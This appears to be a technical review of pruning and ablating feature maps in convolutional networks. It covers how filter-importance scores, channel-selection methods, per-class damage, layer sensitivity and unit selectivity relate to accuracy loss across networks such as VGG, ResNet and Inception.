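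The version with dropout withstood the removal of almost half of its filters, starting with those with the lowest values, which is the study's closest result to removal without loss. But this network had already been trained to work with a random half of its filters, and Morcos and colleagues found that small networks tolerate random removal up to their dropout rate. The ranking may therefore have contributed little to the result. Removing the same number of filters at random from the same network would show whether it did. The version without dropout broke down when about 20% of its filters were removed at random. The network with dropout still depended on a few filters, since removing the top 30 destroyed its performance.

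A ranking of Inception-v3's weakest filters would be unreliable. The filters' values add up to roughly the total accuracy, so the average filter contributes 74/17,216, or about 0.004 percentage points, which is less than the estimation method's tolerance of 0.01 points. The method is designed to find the 100 most important filters, and it stops sampling a filter once it is clear whether that filter is in the top 100. It therefore can't determine whether a filter is the least important or merely below average.

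### Choosing channels as a group

Shu proposes covariance-volume selection, a way of choosing channels that takes duplicates into account. For each image in a dataset, the method averages the activation of every channel in the network's final convolutional layer over all positions, then subtracts the channel's mean over all the images. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of these responses, and $\Sigma_S$ the part of it that belongs to a set of channels $S$. If each channel in $S$ is treated as a vector with one number per image, $\det(\Sigma_S)$ is, up to a constant scale, the squared volume of the box with these vectors as its edges. Longer edges increase the volume, while edges that point in nearly the same direction flatten the box and reduce it.

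Finding the set with the largest volume is too slow in general, so Shu adds one channel at a time. The first is the channel with the largest variance. After that, each step picks the channel with the most variance that the chosen ones cannot predict linearly:

$$r_i=\Sigma_{ii}-\Sigma_{iS}\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,\Sigma_{Si}$$

This is the same unexplained variance that limits least-squares compensation. For example, suppose channels A and B each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3.6, while channel C has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with both. Once the method has chosen A, the unexplained variance of B is 4 − 3.6²/4 = 0.76, while that of C is still 1. The method so picks C next, even though B's total variance is four times as large.

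Shu compared this method against keeping the channels with the highest activation energy and against keeping random channels, averaged over 50 selections. Shu trained a new linear probe on each set of remaining channels.

With 90% of ConvNeXt-Base's 1,024 final-layer channels gone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.23% to 87.50%. But the choice of channels made no difference at this level. The most energetic channels gave 87.44% and random ones 87.51%. In ConvNeXt-Base the methods separated clearly only at 98%, but in some other networks the gap opened earlier. With 95% of ResNet-50's channels gone, covariance-volume selection reached 84.03% on dog breeds and random choice 73.84%. These are the results with 98% gone, which leaves 21 channels in ConvNeXt-Base and DenseNet-121, and 41 in ResNet-50:

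| Network and dataset | All channels | Covariance volume | Highest energy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, CIFAR-100 | 88.23% | 82.20% | 80.17% | 80.72% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.23% | 75.55% | 74.22% | 75.14% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 82.60% | 70.00% | 67.19% | 59.59% |
| ResNet-50, dog breeds | 89.34% | 81.18% | 80.05% | 54.93% |

Covariance-volume selection did best in every test with 98% of channels removed, but not always when fewer were removed. With 90% of its channels removed, ResNet-18 classified pet breeds with 77.57% accuracy using this method, 78.64% when the remaining channels were chosen at random and 79.72% when the most energetic ones were kept. The loss also depends on the network. On dog breeds, removing 90% of the channels by covariance volume lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points in ConvNeXt-Base, about 4 in ResNet-50, about 7 in DenseNet-121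 and more than 10 in ResNet-18.

The method has some weaknesses. It uses no labels, so it may keep a channel that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the task. It also depends on scale, so multiplying a channel by ten makes the method far more likely to keep it, even though the channel contains no more information.

### Why the strongest channels can do worse than random ones

In two rows of the table, keeping the most energetic channels works slightly worse than keeping random ones. One likely reason is that the strongest channels respond to the same things, so when only a few are kept, most of them carry the same kind of information. A random choice is less likely to concentrate on one group. In the example with channels A, B and C, ranking by variance keeps A and B, which are nearly duplicates, and loses everything C contributes.

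Another reason is that energy includes the channel's mean. If a channel has a single value for each image, its average square equals the square of its mean plus its variance. A channel that always has the value 10 has an energy of 100, and a channel that is 0 for half of the images and 8 for the other half has an energy of 32. The constant channel ranks higher, but it can't help tell any two images apart.

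For ConvNeXt-Base, the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy with the most energetic channels was 0.55 points below the random average, and the standard deviation across random choices was 0.46 points, so roughly one random choice in eight or nine would do as badly. The result for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is less likely to be chance, at 0.92 points below the average with a standard deviation of 0.26. Shu also reports a gap of two points for ConvNeXt-Base on artificially corrupted images, but the accuracies for energetic and random channels in that test are identical to two decimal places at four other levels of removal, which looks like a copying error.

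On dog breeds, the same ranking by energy beat random choice by 25 points in ResNet-50. Perhaps many of that network's channels hardly respond to photographs of dogs, so a random choice of 41 includes many of them. Ranking by energy helps when many channels are nearly silent, but it can do harm when the strong ones are alike. Dosovitskiy and Brox dropped the least active entries separately for each image, which avoids silent features in a way that no fixed set of channels can.

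### After fine-tuning, the score matters little

When a pruned network gets further training, the differences between importance scores mostly disappear. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues compared six scores under the same conditions: two filter norms, the Taylor score, the Kullback-Leibler score, a measure of each map's influence on the next layer, and a score that removes filters similar to many others. No score was clearly best, and the simple norms did about as well as the more elaborate scores, despite the objection about batch normalisation.

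They call their method random pruning, but the channels it removes aren't random. The random part is how many channels each layer loses. Inside a layer, the ones with the lowest scores go. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score all the channels of a trained network.
2. Draw a random share of channels to remove for each layer, many times over, and keep the draws that give the required amount of computation. A lower limit on the share that stays prevents any layer from losing nearly everything.
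3. Delete the lowest-scoring channels and adjust the remaining weights so that the feature maps come close to those of the original network.
4. Fine-tune the five most accurate networks for a few epochs, then fine-tune the best of them for longer.

MobileNetV2 is a small network for phones. Without the adjustment in step 3, removing 30% of its computation can raise its error to 90%, which is too high for comparing candidates.

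Networks pruned in this way matched or beat those from many specialised pruning methods. Most methods were within about one percentage point of one another in accuracy, and close to the original network. Even methods that also redesign the network's architecture were less than 0.5 points ahead on ImageNet. The length of fine-tuning strongly affected accuracy, so a method can look better than others simply because it uses longer fine-tuning.

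These results show that the choice of score for ranking channels within a layer hardly matters. Every network in the comparison used some ranking, so the results do not show that ranking is unnecessary. Testing that would require removing the same number of channels from each layer, either by rank or at random, and fine-tuning the networks equally. The closest evidence is the experiment by Meyes and colleagues, where retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost to random removal.

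The scores may perform alike for two reasons. Fine-tuning lets the surviving filters compensate for the deleted ones, so a poor choice does less lasting harm. And the search selects the best of many candidates, which can make up for a weak score. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues also found that networks with similar numbers of channels in each layer have similar accuracy, so a random search only needs to find a combination close to the best one.

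### Losses that average accuracy hides

Removing filters can make a network much worse at recognising one class even when overall accuracy hardly changes. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such filters in Inception-v3. They set aside the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their Shapley value for a single class. For each of four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the 40 top-ranked filters sharply reduced the share of that class's images that the network recognised, but left overall accuracy intact.

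For carousels, removing 10 filters reduced the share to 20%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. These figures are rough because each class had only 25 test images, so 8% is two images, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance. None of these filters would have ranked near the top by overall accuracy.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured this sort of damage in ordinary pruning. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning, and 30 without pruning. They gradually removed individual weights with small absolute values during training, so the networks could adapt.

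For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 intact ones:

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images with a different answer (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
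| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy by about 4 points, but the change differed from that average for nearly two thirds of the classes. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, and the losses were typically far larger than the gains.

Removing 30% of the weights may have caused little or no uneven damage. At a significance level of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks whose weights they had merely stored as 16-bit numbers, which should hardly change the answers. They found 58 affected classes and 2,019 images with a different answer, about the same as after removing 30% of the weights. The numbers after removing 70% and 90% were well above these levels.

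The images whose classification changed after pruning were already difficult. The intact networks classified only 39.81% of them correctly, against 76.75% of all test images. In a study with 85 participants, 59% of a sample of these images showed several objects that could each justify a label, compared with 40% of other images. About 44% required a distinction between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9%. For 20%, the official label was wrong or the image did not show enough to determine it, compared with 9%. Some of the changed answers are therefore not really mistakes, but the pruned networks were worse at real distinctions between similar classes. They also lost more accuracy than intact networks on blurred, noisy or unusually difficult photographs.

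The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-10, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected two of the ten classes and changed the most common answer for 2.16% of the images, compared with 10.27% on ImageNet. An experiment on CIFAR-10 can therefore make removal look safer than it would be on a harder task. These figures don't apply directly to removing whole maps, which is coarser than removing single weights, but there is no obvious reason why the damage would be more evenly spread.

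### When removal improves a network

Removing maps can even lower a network's error. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used frozen pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained only a small network on top of them to predict the ratings. The researchers then removed maps from one late convolutional layer, one at a time and without any retraining. At each step they removed the map whose removal reduced the prediction error most, and they stopped when no removal reduced it further.

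The error fell in all six networks. Barlow Twins, a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images, improved the most. After 28% of the layer's maps were removed, its typical error fell from 7.10 to 5.29 points, and the correlation between its predictions and the human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.80. DenseNet-161 lost 41% of its maps, but its error fell only from 7.48 to 7.13 points.

However, the method chose the maps and measured the error on the same images. There were only about 137 images, and Barlow Twins has 2,048 maps in that layer. With so many maps and so few images, some maps will raise the error by coincidence, and removing them lowers the error on those images without improving the network. Re Depaolini and Hasson say that the improvement doesn't count as generalisation. They wanted to find the maps that mattered for these particular images.

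They report only a slight improvement when they chose the maps on one set of images and tested on another, and their figures give little support even for that. On the separate test images, ten unpruned versions of Barlow Twins had an average error of 7.01, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The best of ten pruned versions had an error of 6.65, but with that spread, the best of ten unpruned versions would be expected to have an error of about 6.63.

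In the two ResNets, the operation also removed less than a whole map. Re Depaolini and Hasson set only the filter's weights to zero. This left its batch normalisation and the shortcut in place, so the map lost only the last block's contribution.

Ghorbani and Zou give better evidence that removal can help, because they tested it on images that were not used to choose which filters to remove. They measured how accurately the SqueezeNet trained on celebrity photographs recognised gender in a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. Some filters had negative Shapley values for accuracy on these faces, meaning that on average they lowered it. Removing the most negative ones raised overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the original celebrity photographs fell slightly.

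The filters were therefore harmful for one set of faces and mildly useful for another. A filter's value can also differ greatly between goals. Ghorbani and Zou scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker fool the network with tiny changes to the image. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the filters' scores for ordinary accuracy. Removing the 16 filters that helped the attacker most cut the original attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. A new attack designed for the altered network could still succeed.

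## Which layers suffer most?

The position of the most fragile layers varies between networks. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the deep layers can lose most of their maps without hurting performance, while in a ResNet-56 trained on the same images, the deep layers are more sensitive than the shallower ones. Layer width, changes in resolution and skip connections often matter more than depth.

### Sensitivity curves

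To make a layer-wise sensitivity curve, researchers remove a growing share of one layer's maps, leave the other layers intact, and plot the accuracy at each step. They repeat this for each layer. *Novel Adaptive Binary Search Strategy-First Hybrid Pyramid- and Clustering-Based CNN Filter Pruning* (2020) contains such curves for the 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 0% to 90% of the filters removed in steps of ten percentage points. The intact network has an accuracy of 91.60%. If a loss of half a percentage point is acceptable, a layer can lose filters until its curve drops below 91.10%.

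Each curve shows the effect of pruning one layer while the rest of the network is intact, so the loss from pruning several layers together need not equal the sum of the individual losses. For example, losses that are harmless in any single layer can accumulate and cause signal collapse.

### VGG-16 and residual networks

Li and colleagues made these curves for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing the filters with the smallest weights first. Each of the six layers with 512 maps could lose at least 60% of its filters without affecting accuracy, and almost 90% with retraining. They suggest this is because these maps, at 4×4 or 2×2, are too small to have much spatial structure. Another likely reason is that ten classes don't require 512 maps. Removing 60% leaves about 205 maps, close to the 100 to 200 neurons that probes needed for CIFAR-10 in Nanda and colleagues' experiments.

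The first layer was less sensitive to pruning than the next few. With 80% of its 64 filters removed, it still has more maps than the image has colour channels. The same cut in the second layer would reduce 64 maps to about 12, which Li and colleagues think may lose significant information. But 12 maps of 32×32 contain 12,288 numbers, four times as many as the image, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation.

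The curves also depend on which filters go first. Layers whose filters differed widely in size were robust, while layers whose filters were all about equally large were sensitive, so a curve partly shows whether a layer has any weak filters. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) instead removed filters that resembled others, also from a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Layers 1, 3, 4, 9, 11 and 12 turned out to be very sensitive, although Li and colleagues had found layers 9, 11 and 12 among the most robust. (A similarity threshold removes a different share from each layer, which may account for part of the disagreement.)

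In residual networks, Li and colleagues began by pruning only the first convolution of each block, because the maps of the second have to match the shortcut. Most layers were robust, and in ResNet-110 some removals raised accuracy without retraining. The sensitive layers were close to the points where the number of maps changes. In ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the first and last blocks of each stage (a run of blocks with the same map size) were also more sensitive than those in between.

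The first block of a stage is sensitive for a structural reason. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the number of maps grows there and the shortcut fills the new maps with zeros, so their content must all come from the block itself. This doesn't explain why the last block of a stage is sensitive too. *PSViT* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a spiking vision transformer, a different kind of network. For most layers, removing up to 32% of the channels lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%, but accuracy fell sharply when more than 64% were removed, particularly in the early layers that reduce the resolution.

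The deeper stages of ResNet-56 were more sensitive to filter removal than the earlier ones, the opposite of the pattern in VGG-16. Li and colleagues therefore removed 60% of the filters in the first stage, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, skipping the most sensitive layers. Width probably explains the difference between the networks, since ResNet-56 has at most 64 maps in a layer and about 0.85 million parameters, while this VGG-16 has up to 512 maps and 15 million parameters.

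The second convolution of a block was also harder to prune than the first. In ResNet-34, removing filters from first convolutions cut computation by 24% and lowered accuracy by about one point. Removing them from second convolutions and shortcuts cut computation by only 7.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.75 points. *Learning to Prune Filters in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found the same difference in ResNet-18.

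### Layers of equal width

Ablations of VGG-19 by Meyes and colleagues show that width alone can't explain which layers suffer most. In each convolutional layer, they removed 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the filters, choosing a reference filter and the filters most similar to it. They used each filter in the layer as the reference in turn and averaged the results.

Removals from layers 33 and 46 lowered accuracy much more than removals elsewhere, especially at 10% removal. Increasing removal from 10% to 25% had almost no effect at layer 40. The layer numbers match positions in the standard PyTorch version of the network, which also counts normalisation, ReLU and pooling steps. If the numbering follows that version, layers 33, 40 and 46 are the 11th, 13th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. All three have 512 filters, and the 13th and 15th also work at the same resolution.

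Meyes and colleagues had expected the layers nearest the input to matter most, since simple features serve many classes. They suggest that the network has duplicates of those features but not of the features in layers 33 and 46, though they did not test this. They zeroed weights in a network with batch normalisation, so some "removed" maps may have kept nonzero values. If those values were larger in some layers than in others, they could also explain part of the difference between layers.

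Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, used a small network with three convolutional layers of 64 filters each, so removing an equal share also means removing an equal number. The network has no batch normalisation in their description, so zeroing a filter's weights and bias really does silence its map. They removed a random half of one layer's filters, repeated this with 100 random draws, and averaged the change in accuracy for each class. (Smaller shares made little difference.)

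The most fragile layer depended on the class. In the network trained on MNIST digits, recognizing 2 and 7 depended most on the third convolutional layer, while recognizing 1, 8 and 9 depended more evenly on all three. In a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters, ablating the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one class and only 0.4 for another. In two of the three networks, classes that were harder to recognize before ablation tended to lose more accuracy, but with only ten classes in each network, this could be chance (p = 0.07 and 0.16).

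In VGG-19, the effect of damaging a layer also varied by class. When Meyes and colleagues removed 10% of the filters in layer 7 or layer 20, performance on one ImageNet class fell more than on the other examples, but it fell less when they removed 10% of the filters in layer 33.

### The way around a damaged block

A residual block adds its result to its own input:

$$y_i=y_{i-1}+f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10. They deleted $f_i$ from one block at a time, which removes every map that the block adds and leaves $y_i=y_{i-1}$. Accuracy dropped noticeably only for blocks that reduce the resolution, and even there the drop was modest. In a 15-layer VGG with 128 maps in every layer, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to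 chance.

Their explanation starts by writing out the sum. For two blocks,

$$y_2=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)$$

The signal can pass through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks offer $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of them, whereas VGG has a single route and any deletion breaks it. The error rose smoothly as more blocks went. With ten blocks deleted it was around 20%, although only $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ routes were left, or about one in a thousand. (The paper gives the ratio as roughly one in a million, which seems to be a slip.)

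A simpler explanation for the robustness than the number of routes is that most blocks make a small change to a running total, so later blocks still receive nearly the total they received in training. This would also explain why shortcuts are so sensitive, since removing maps from a shortcut changes the total that all later blocks receive, while removing them from inside a block affects only what that block adds. The number of routes can't fully explain the robustness, because closing half of them had almost no effect.

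Later tests limit how far the result extends. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) removed random blocks from several trained networks. With a third of its blocks removed, ViT-B, a vision transformer that also has skip connections, had close to zero accuracy. RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large kernels, was more robust. The comparison left out ResNet because it was "much more fragile than ViT-B". Veit and colleagues' networks had 54 and 66 blocks, and each block probably contributes more to the total in a network with far fewer.

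The damage also depends on which layers are removed. In *Stimulative Training of Residual Networks* (2022), deleting four layers from a MobileNetV3 trained on CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy by anywhere from less than 5% to more than 35%, depending on the combination. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that removing self-attention layers from vision transformers does more harm than removing the same number of MLP layers.

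Networks without skip connections can also be robust to changes in their layers. *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) replaced a layer's kernels with simplified versions and measured how much of the kernels' norm this discarded. A single layer of ResNet-50 could lose up to half of its norm with little effect on accuracy, and a four-layer network without skip connections was about as robust. When eight convolutional layers were simplified at once, accuracy stayed about the same up to an average norm loss of 40% on CIFAR-10, but only up to 17% on CIFAR-100. A layer can thus be simplified considerably even where deleting it, as in Veit and colleagues' VGG, would make the network fail.

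### A starved input layer

The most thorough study of a single fragile layer concerns network traffic instead of images. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, a September 2026 preprint, Md Anas Biswas pruned a small detector that assigns traffic records to 34 types, 33 of them attacks. The detector treats the 39 measurements in a record as a one-dimensional sequence. Its first layer has 192 weights (64 filters with three weights each), while its second has 24,576.

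Biswas removed individual weights, not whole filters. The standard recipe deletes the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, then fine-tunes the rest for eight epochs. This leaves the first layer with 38 weights, and about 29 of its 64 filters lose all three and no longer respond to the input. The measure is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. These are the averages over five separately trained detectors:

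| Treatment | First-layer weights kept | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 192 | 0.542 |
| 80% removed from every layer | 38 | 0.271 |
| The same, then batch-norm recalibration | 38 | 0.502 |
| 80% removed overall, with one threshold for all layers | 136 | 0.527 |
| 80% removed from every layer except the first | 192 | 0.529 |

Protecting 192 weights therefore prevents nearly all the damage. The total number of weights left can't be the cause, because a fully connected network with even fewer weights remaining lost only 0.013. When Biswas cut that network's input layer to 38 weights, it failed as well.

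One of the experiments comes close to removing whole feature maps. Biswas kept 96 first-layer weights and varied how they were distributed across the 64 filters. Even after fine-tuning, macro-F1 fell by 0.212 when the weights were concentrated in 32 complete filters and the other 32 were deleted, compared with 0.018 when the weights were spread over all 64.

The share of filters still connected predicted the damage better than the number did. With 38 weights left in the first layer, a version with 32 filters kept 28 connected and lost 0.047, while a version with 128 filters kept 38 connected and lost 0.318. The wider network's later layers had learned to use 128 maps, which may be why it lost so much with only 38.

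Recalibration after fine-tuning recovered 85% of the loss without changing any weights. Nearly all of this came from updating the means in the first normalisation layer, while updating only the variances recovered just 0.5%. Signal collapse, by contrast, affects the variances and is best corrected in the late layers. Recalibration before fine-tuning did not help, with macro-F1 going from 0.008 to 0.006. The pruned detector therefore had to adapt its weights first, and fine-tuning left a few channels with badly wrong stored means.

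On a second traffic dataset, the standard recipe lowered macro-F1 by a similar amount (0.256), but recalibration recovered only 38% of the drop. Protecting the first layer still prevented about three quarters of the drop.

This failure is much less likely in image networks. If each weight has an 80% chance of deletion, a filter with three weights loses all of them 51% of the time (0.8³). A filter in VGG-16's first layer has 27 weights, nine for each colour channel, and loses all of them only 0.2% of the time. The nearest equivalent in image networks is probably MobileNet's depthwise layer, where each filter has nine weights, is applied to a single map, and would lose all its weights 13% of the time. Biswas also says that the mechanism doesn't explain uneven damage in large image networks, whose first layers have thousands of weights and usually aren't pruned.

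Removing whole filters disconnects maps in any network, but the traffic detector is a poor guide to how much performance other networks lose. Li and colleagues removed half of the filters in the first layer and in layers 8 to 13 of VGG-16, and its error after retraining was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before pruning. It should still be risky in other networks to remove the same share of filters from every layer without checking how few that leaves in the smallest one.

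### Are early layers fragile?

The strongest evidence that they are comes from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). Its experiment on ResNet-50 set a random share of the features to zero at the entrance to each of the four stages, or just before the final averaging, and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

| Where the features were removed | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
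| Before stage 1 | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| Before stage 2 | 45.09% | 4.91% | 0.23% |
| Before stage 3 | 69.19% | 28.35% | 0.52% |
| Before stage 4 | 73.95% | 64.12% | 18.95% |
| Before the final averaging | 75.74% | 75.21% | 73.57% |

Removing a quarter of the features before stage 1 reduces the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the same share before stage 4 has little effect. The number of features doesn't explain the difference, since both stages receive 200,704 entries for a standard image (64 maps of 56×56 at stage 1 and 1,024 maps of 14×14 at stage 4).

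But the experiment is about as hard on early layers as it could be. The zeros enter the shortcut as well as the blocks, so the shortcut doesn't carry an undamaged copy of the signal. If the removal hit scattered entries, as the description suggests, it also left dark specks across fairly detailed maps, which the next filters would probably treat as texture. The experiment also apparently involved no rescaling or recalibration, so damage before stage 1 passes through all 16 blocks with outdated statistics, while damage before stage 4 passes through only three. Repeating the test with recalibrated statistics would show how much of the fragility comes from lost information.

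Other experiments contradict the rule. In Li and colleagues' VGG-16, the first layer was fairly robust, and in VGG-19, the two most fragile layers were late ones. *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022) trained a network whose blocks consist of parallel sub-networks, each assigned to certain classes. Removing the sub-networks assigned to an image's class did much less harm in early blocks than in deep ones. However, that network learned to specialise, and the paper suggests that its early sub-networks still produce simple features useful for any class, which would make them easier to replace.

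How fragile early layers look also depends on whether layers are compared by the number of maps removed, the share removed, or the computation saved. Removing 32 maps takes half of VGG-16's first layer but only 6% of a layer with 512 maps, so the first layer will look worse in a comparison by number than in one by share. For someone who wants a faster network, the fair comparison is by computation saved. Based on Li and colleagues' operation counts, removing one map from VGG-16's second layer saves about 24 times as much computation as removing one from the twelfth, so removing the second-layer map can be worthwhile even if it does more damage.

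Pruning methods can also avoid setting the share of maps to remove from each layer. *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) describes a method that can rank the maps of all layers in a single list. The method silences one map at a time, measures the change in loss on a small batch of images, and tests the maps that look safest to remove more often. It then deletes the maps at the top of the list, whichever layers they are in. Like other methods that score maps by removing them one at a time, it can still delete a whole group of duplicates.

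Which layers seem fragile may also depend on whether we measure accuracy or reconstruction. ResNet-50 can lose three quarters of its features just before the final averaging because the classifier uses only each map's average over all positions. An inversion network would need the positions to place objects correctly, so the same removal could damage a reconstruction considerably. In AlexNet, removing a random half of the entries harmed reconstruction even in FC6 and FC7, fully connected layers close to the output.

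## Does a map's importance follow from what it represents?

What a map responds to predicts fairly well which classes will lose accuracy when the map is removed, but it is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy will fall. Researchers disagreed about this for several years, partly because some measured the loss in single classes and others the loss across all classes.

### Class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues describe what a unit represents with an index from neuroscience. They average a map over all its positions, then over all the test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, then

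$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A map whose activity averages 6 for its preferred class and 2 for the others has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the map is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

The index ignores how strong the map is. Averages of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.5, although removing such a faint map might barely affect the network. The index also doesn't measure how much information a map carries about the class. In a task with ten equally common classes, a map that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1, but knowing whether it is active gives only 0.47 bits of information about the class. A map that averages 6 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five gives a full bit, yet its selectivity is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They repeated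 their tests with mutual information, which includes information about several classes, and it was generally a poor predictor of importance too.

### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time from networks trained on correct labels and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective maps tended to raise the loss less. In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

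Separate correlations for each layer show that nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship.

The correlation of −0.428 covers the whole CIFAR-10 network, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Selectivity rose with depth, while removing maps did more harm in the early layers. These two trends would produce a negative correlation across the network even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.

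Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the sum of a filter's absolute weights, which earlier pruning research had found to predict importance. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. This is limited evidence against selectivity as a predictor of importance, because two measures can each predict importance without being correlated with each other. For instance, importance could depend partly on a map's strength and partly on its content.

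Batch normalisation, which made networks more robust to random ablation, also made their maps much less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers about how the network works. They add that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not hold for simpler features.

### One class at a time

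Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. They removed one unit at a time without retraining and measured the change in validation accuracy for each class.

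One map in the fifth convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The overall drop is the average over 365 classes, so the class drops add up to about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Removing a map that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

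Removing a single map from any of the network's three later convolutional layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half the maps in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Even if a removal only changes a few answers at random, the largest of 365 class drops will usually be above zero. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues mixed all the maps of a layer by a random rotation, set one of the resulting combinations to zero, and then reversed the rotation. Like an ordinary ablation, this removes one direction from the representation, but the direction no longer corresponds to a single map. The largest class drops were smaller than for real maps, so picking the worst of many classes does not fully explain the damage to particular classes when a real map is removed.

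For each class, they also removed several units from the fifth layer, at each step choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Averaged over all classes, accuracy on the targeted class fell by about 28% after five removals and by more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

### Why the two measures disagree

Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes. Removing map A lowers accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points. Removing map B lowers accuracy on every class, and therefore overall, by one point. Map A is more selective. B is more than three times as important as A if importance is measured by overall accuracy, but A is 30 times as important as B if it is measured by the largest drop in any class.

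Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units from their networks did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. The first result matches what Morcos and colleagues had found, so the two sets of measurements are compatible.

The number of classes can't explain everything, though. CIFAR-10 has only ten, so a loss of 30 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by three points, yet Morcos and colleagues found the clearest negative correlation there. The difference between early and late layers probably contributes more in that case.

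### How strong is the link to single classes?

Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, accept that selectivity is related to the largest class drop but call the relationship weak. They give a correlation of about −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The correlation is negative because drops are recorded as negative numbers, so removing more selective units tends to do more damage. Barrett and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues for the measure, and it isn't clear who calculated the figure. They conclude that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many were unimportant.

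A selective unit might be unimportant for several reasons. It may be too weak to affect the next layer, since the selectivity index doesn't measure strength. The next layer may give it small weights. Other units may also respond to the same class, so that removing one of them changes little. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both the overall drop in accuracy and the largest drop for any single class, which suggests that strength matters.

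Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one can predict which class a unit matters to most. They trained five AlexNets on Places from different starting weights. Using the units of three networks, they then trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy drops most when a unit is removed, given the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On the other two networks, the classifier named the right class for 38.1% of the units, which is far better than chance but still wrong for most units.

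Two other descriptions of a unit gave almost the same result. The classifier was right for 38.3% of the units when it used correlations between a unit's activity and the predicted class probabilities, and for 38.7% when it used the unit's match to a list of visual concepts. The fifth layer has 256 maps, so the test covered 512 units, and the best and worst of these results differ by three units. This evidence gives no reason to prefer one description over another.

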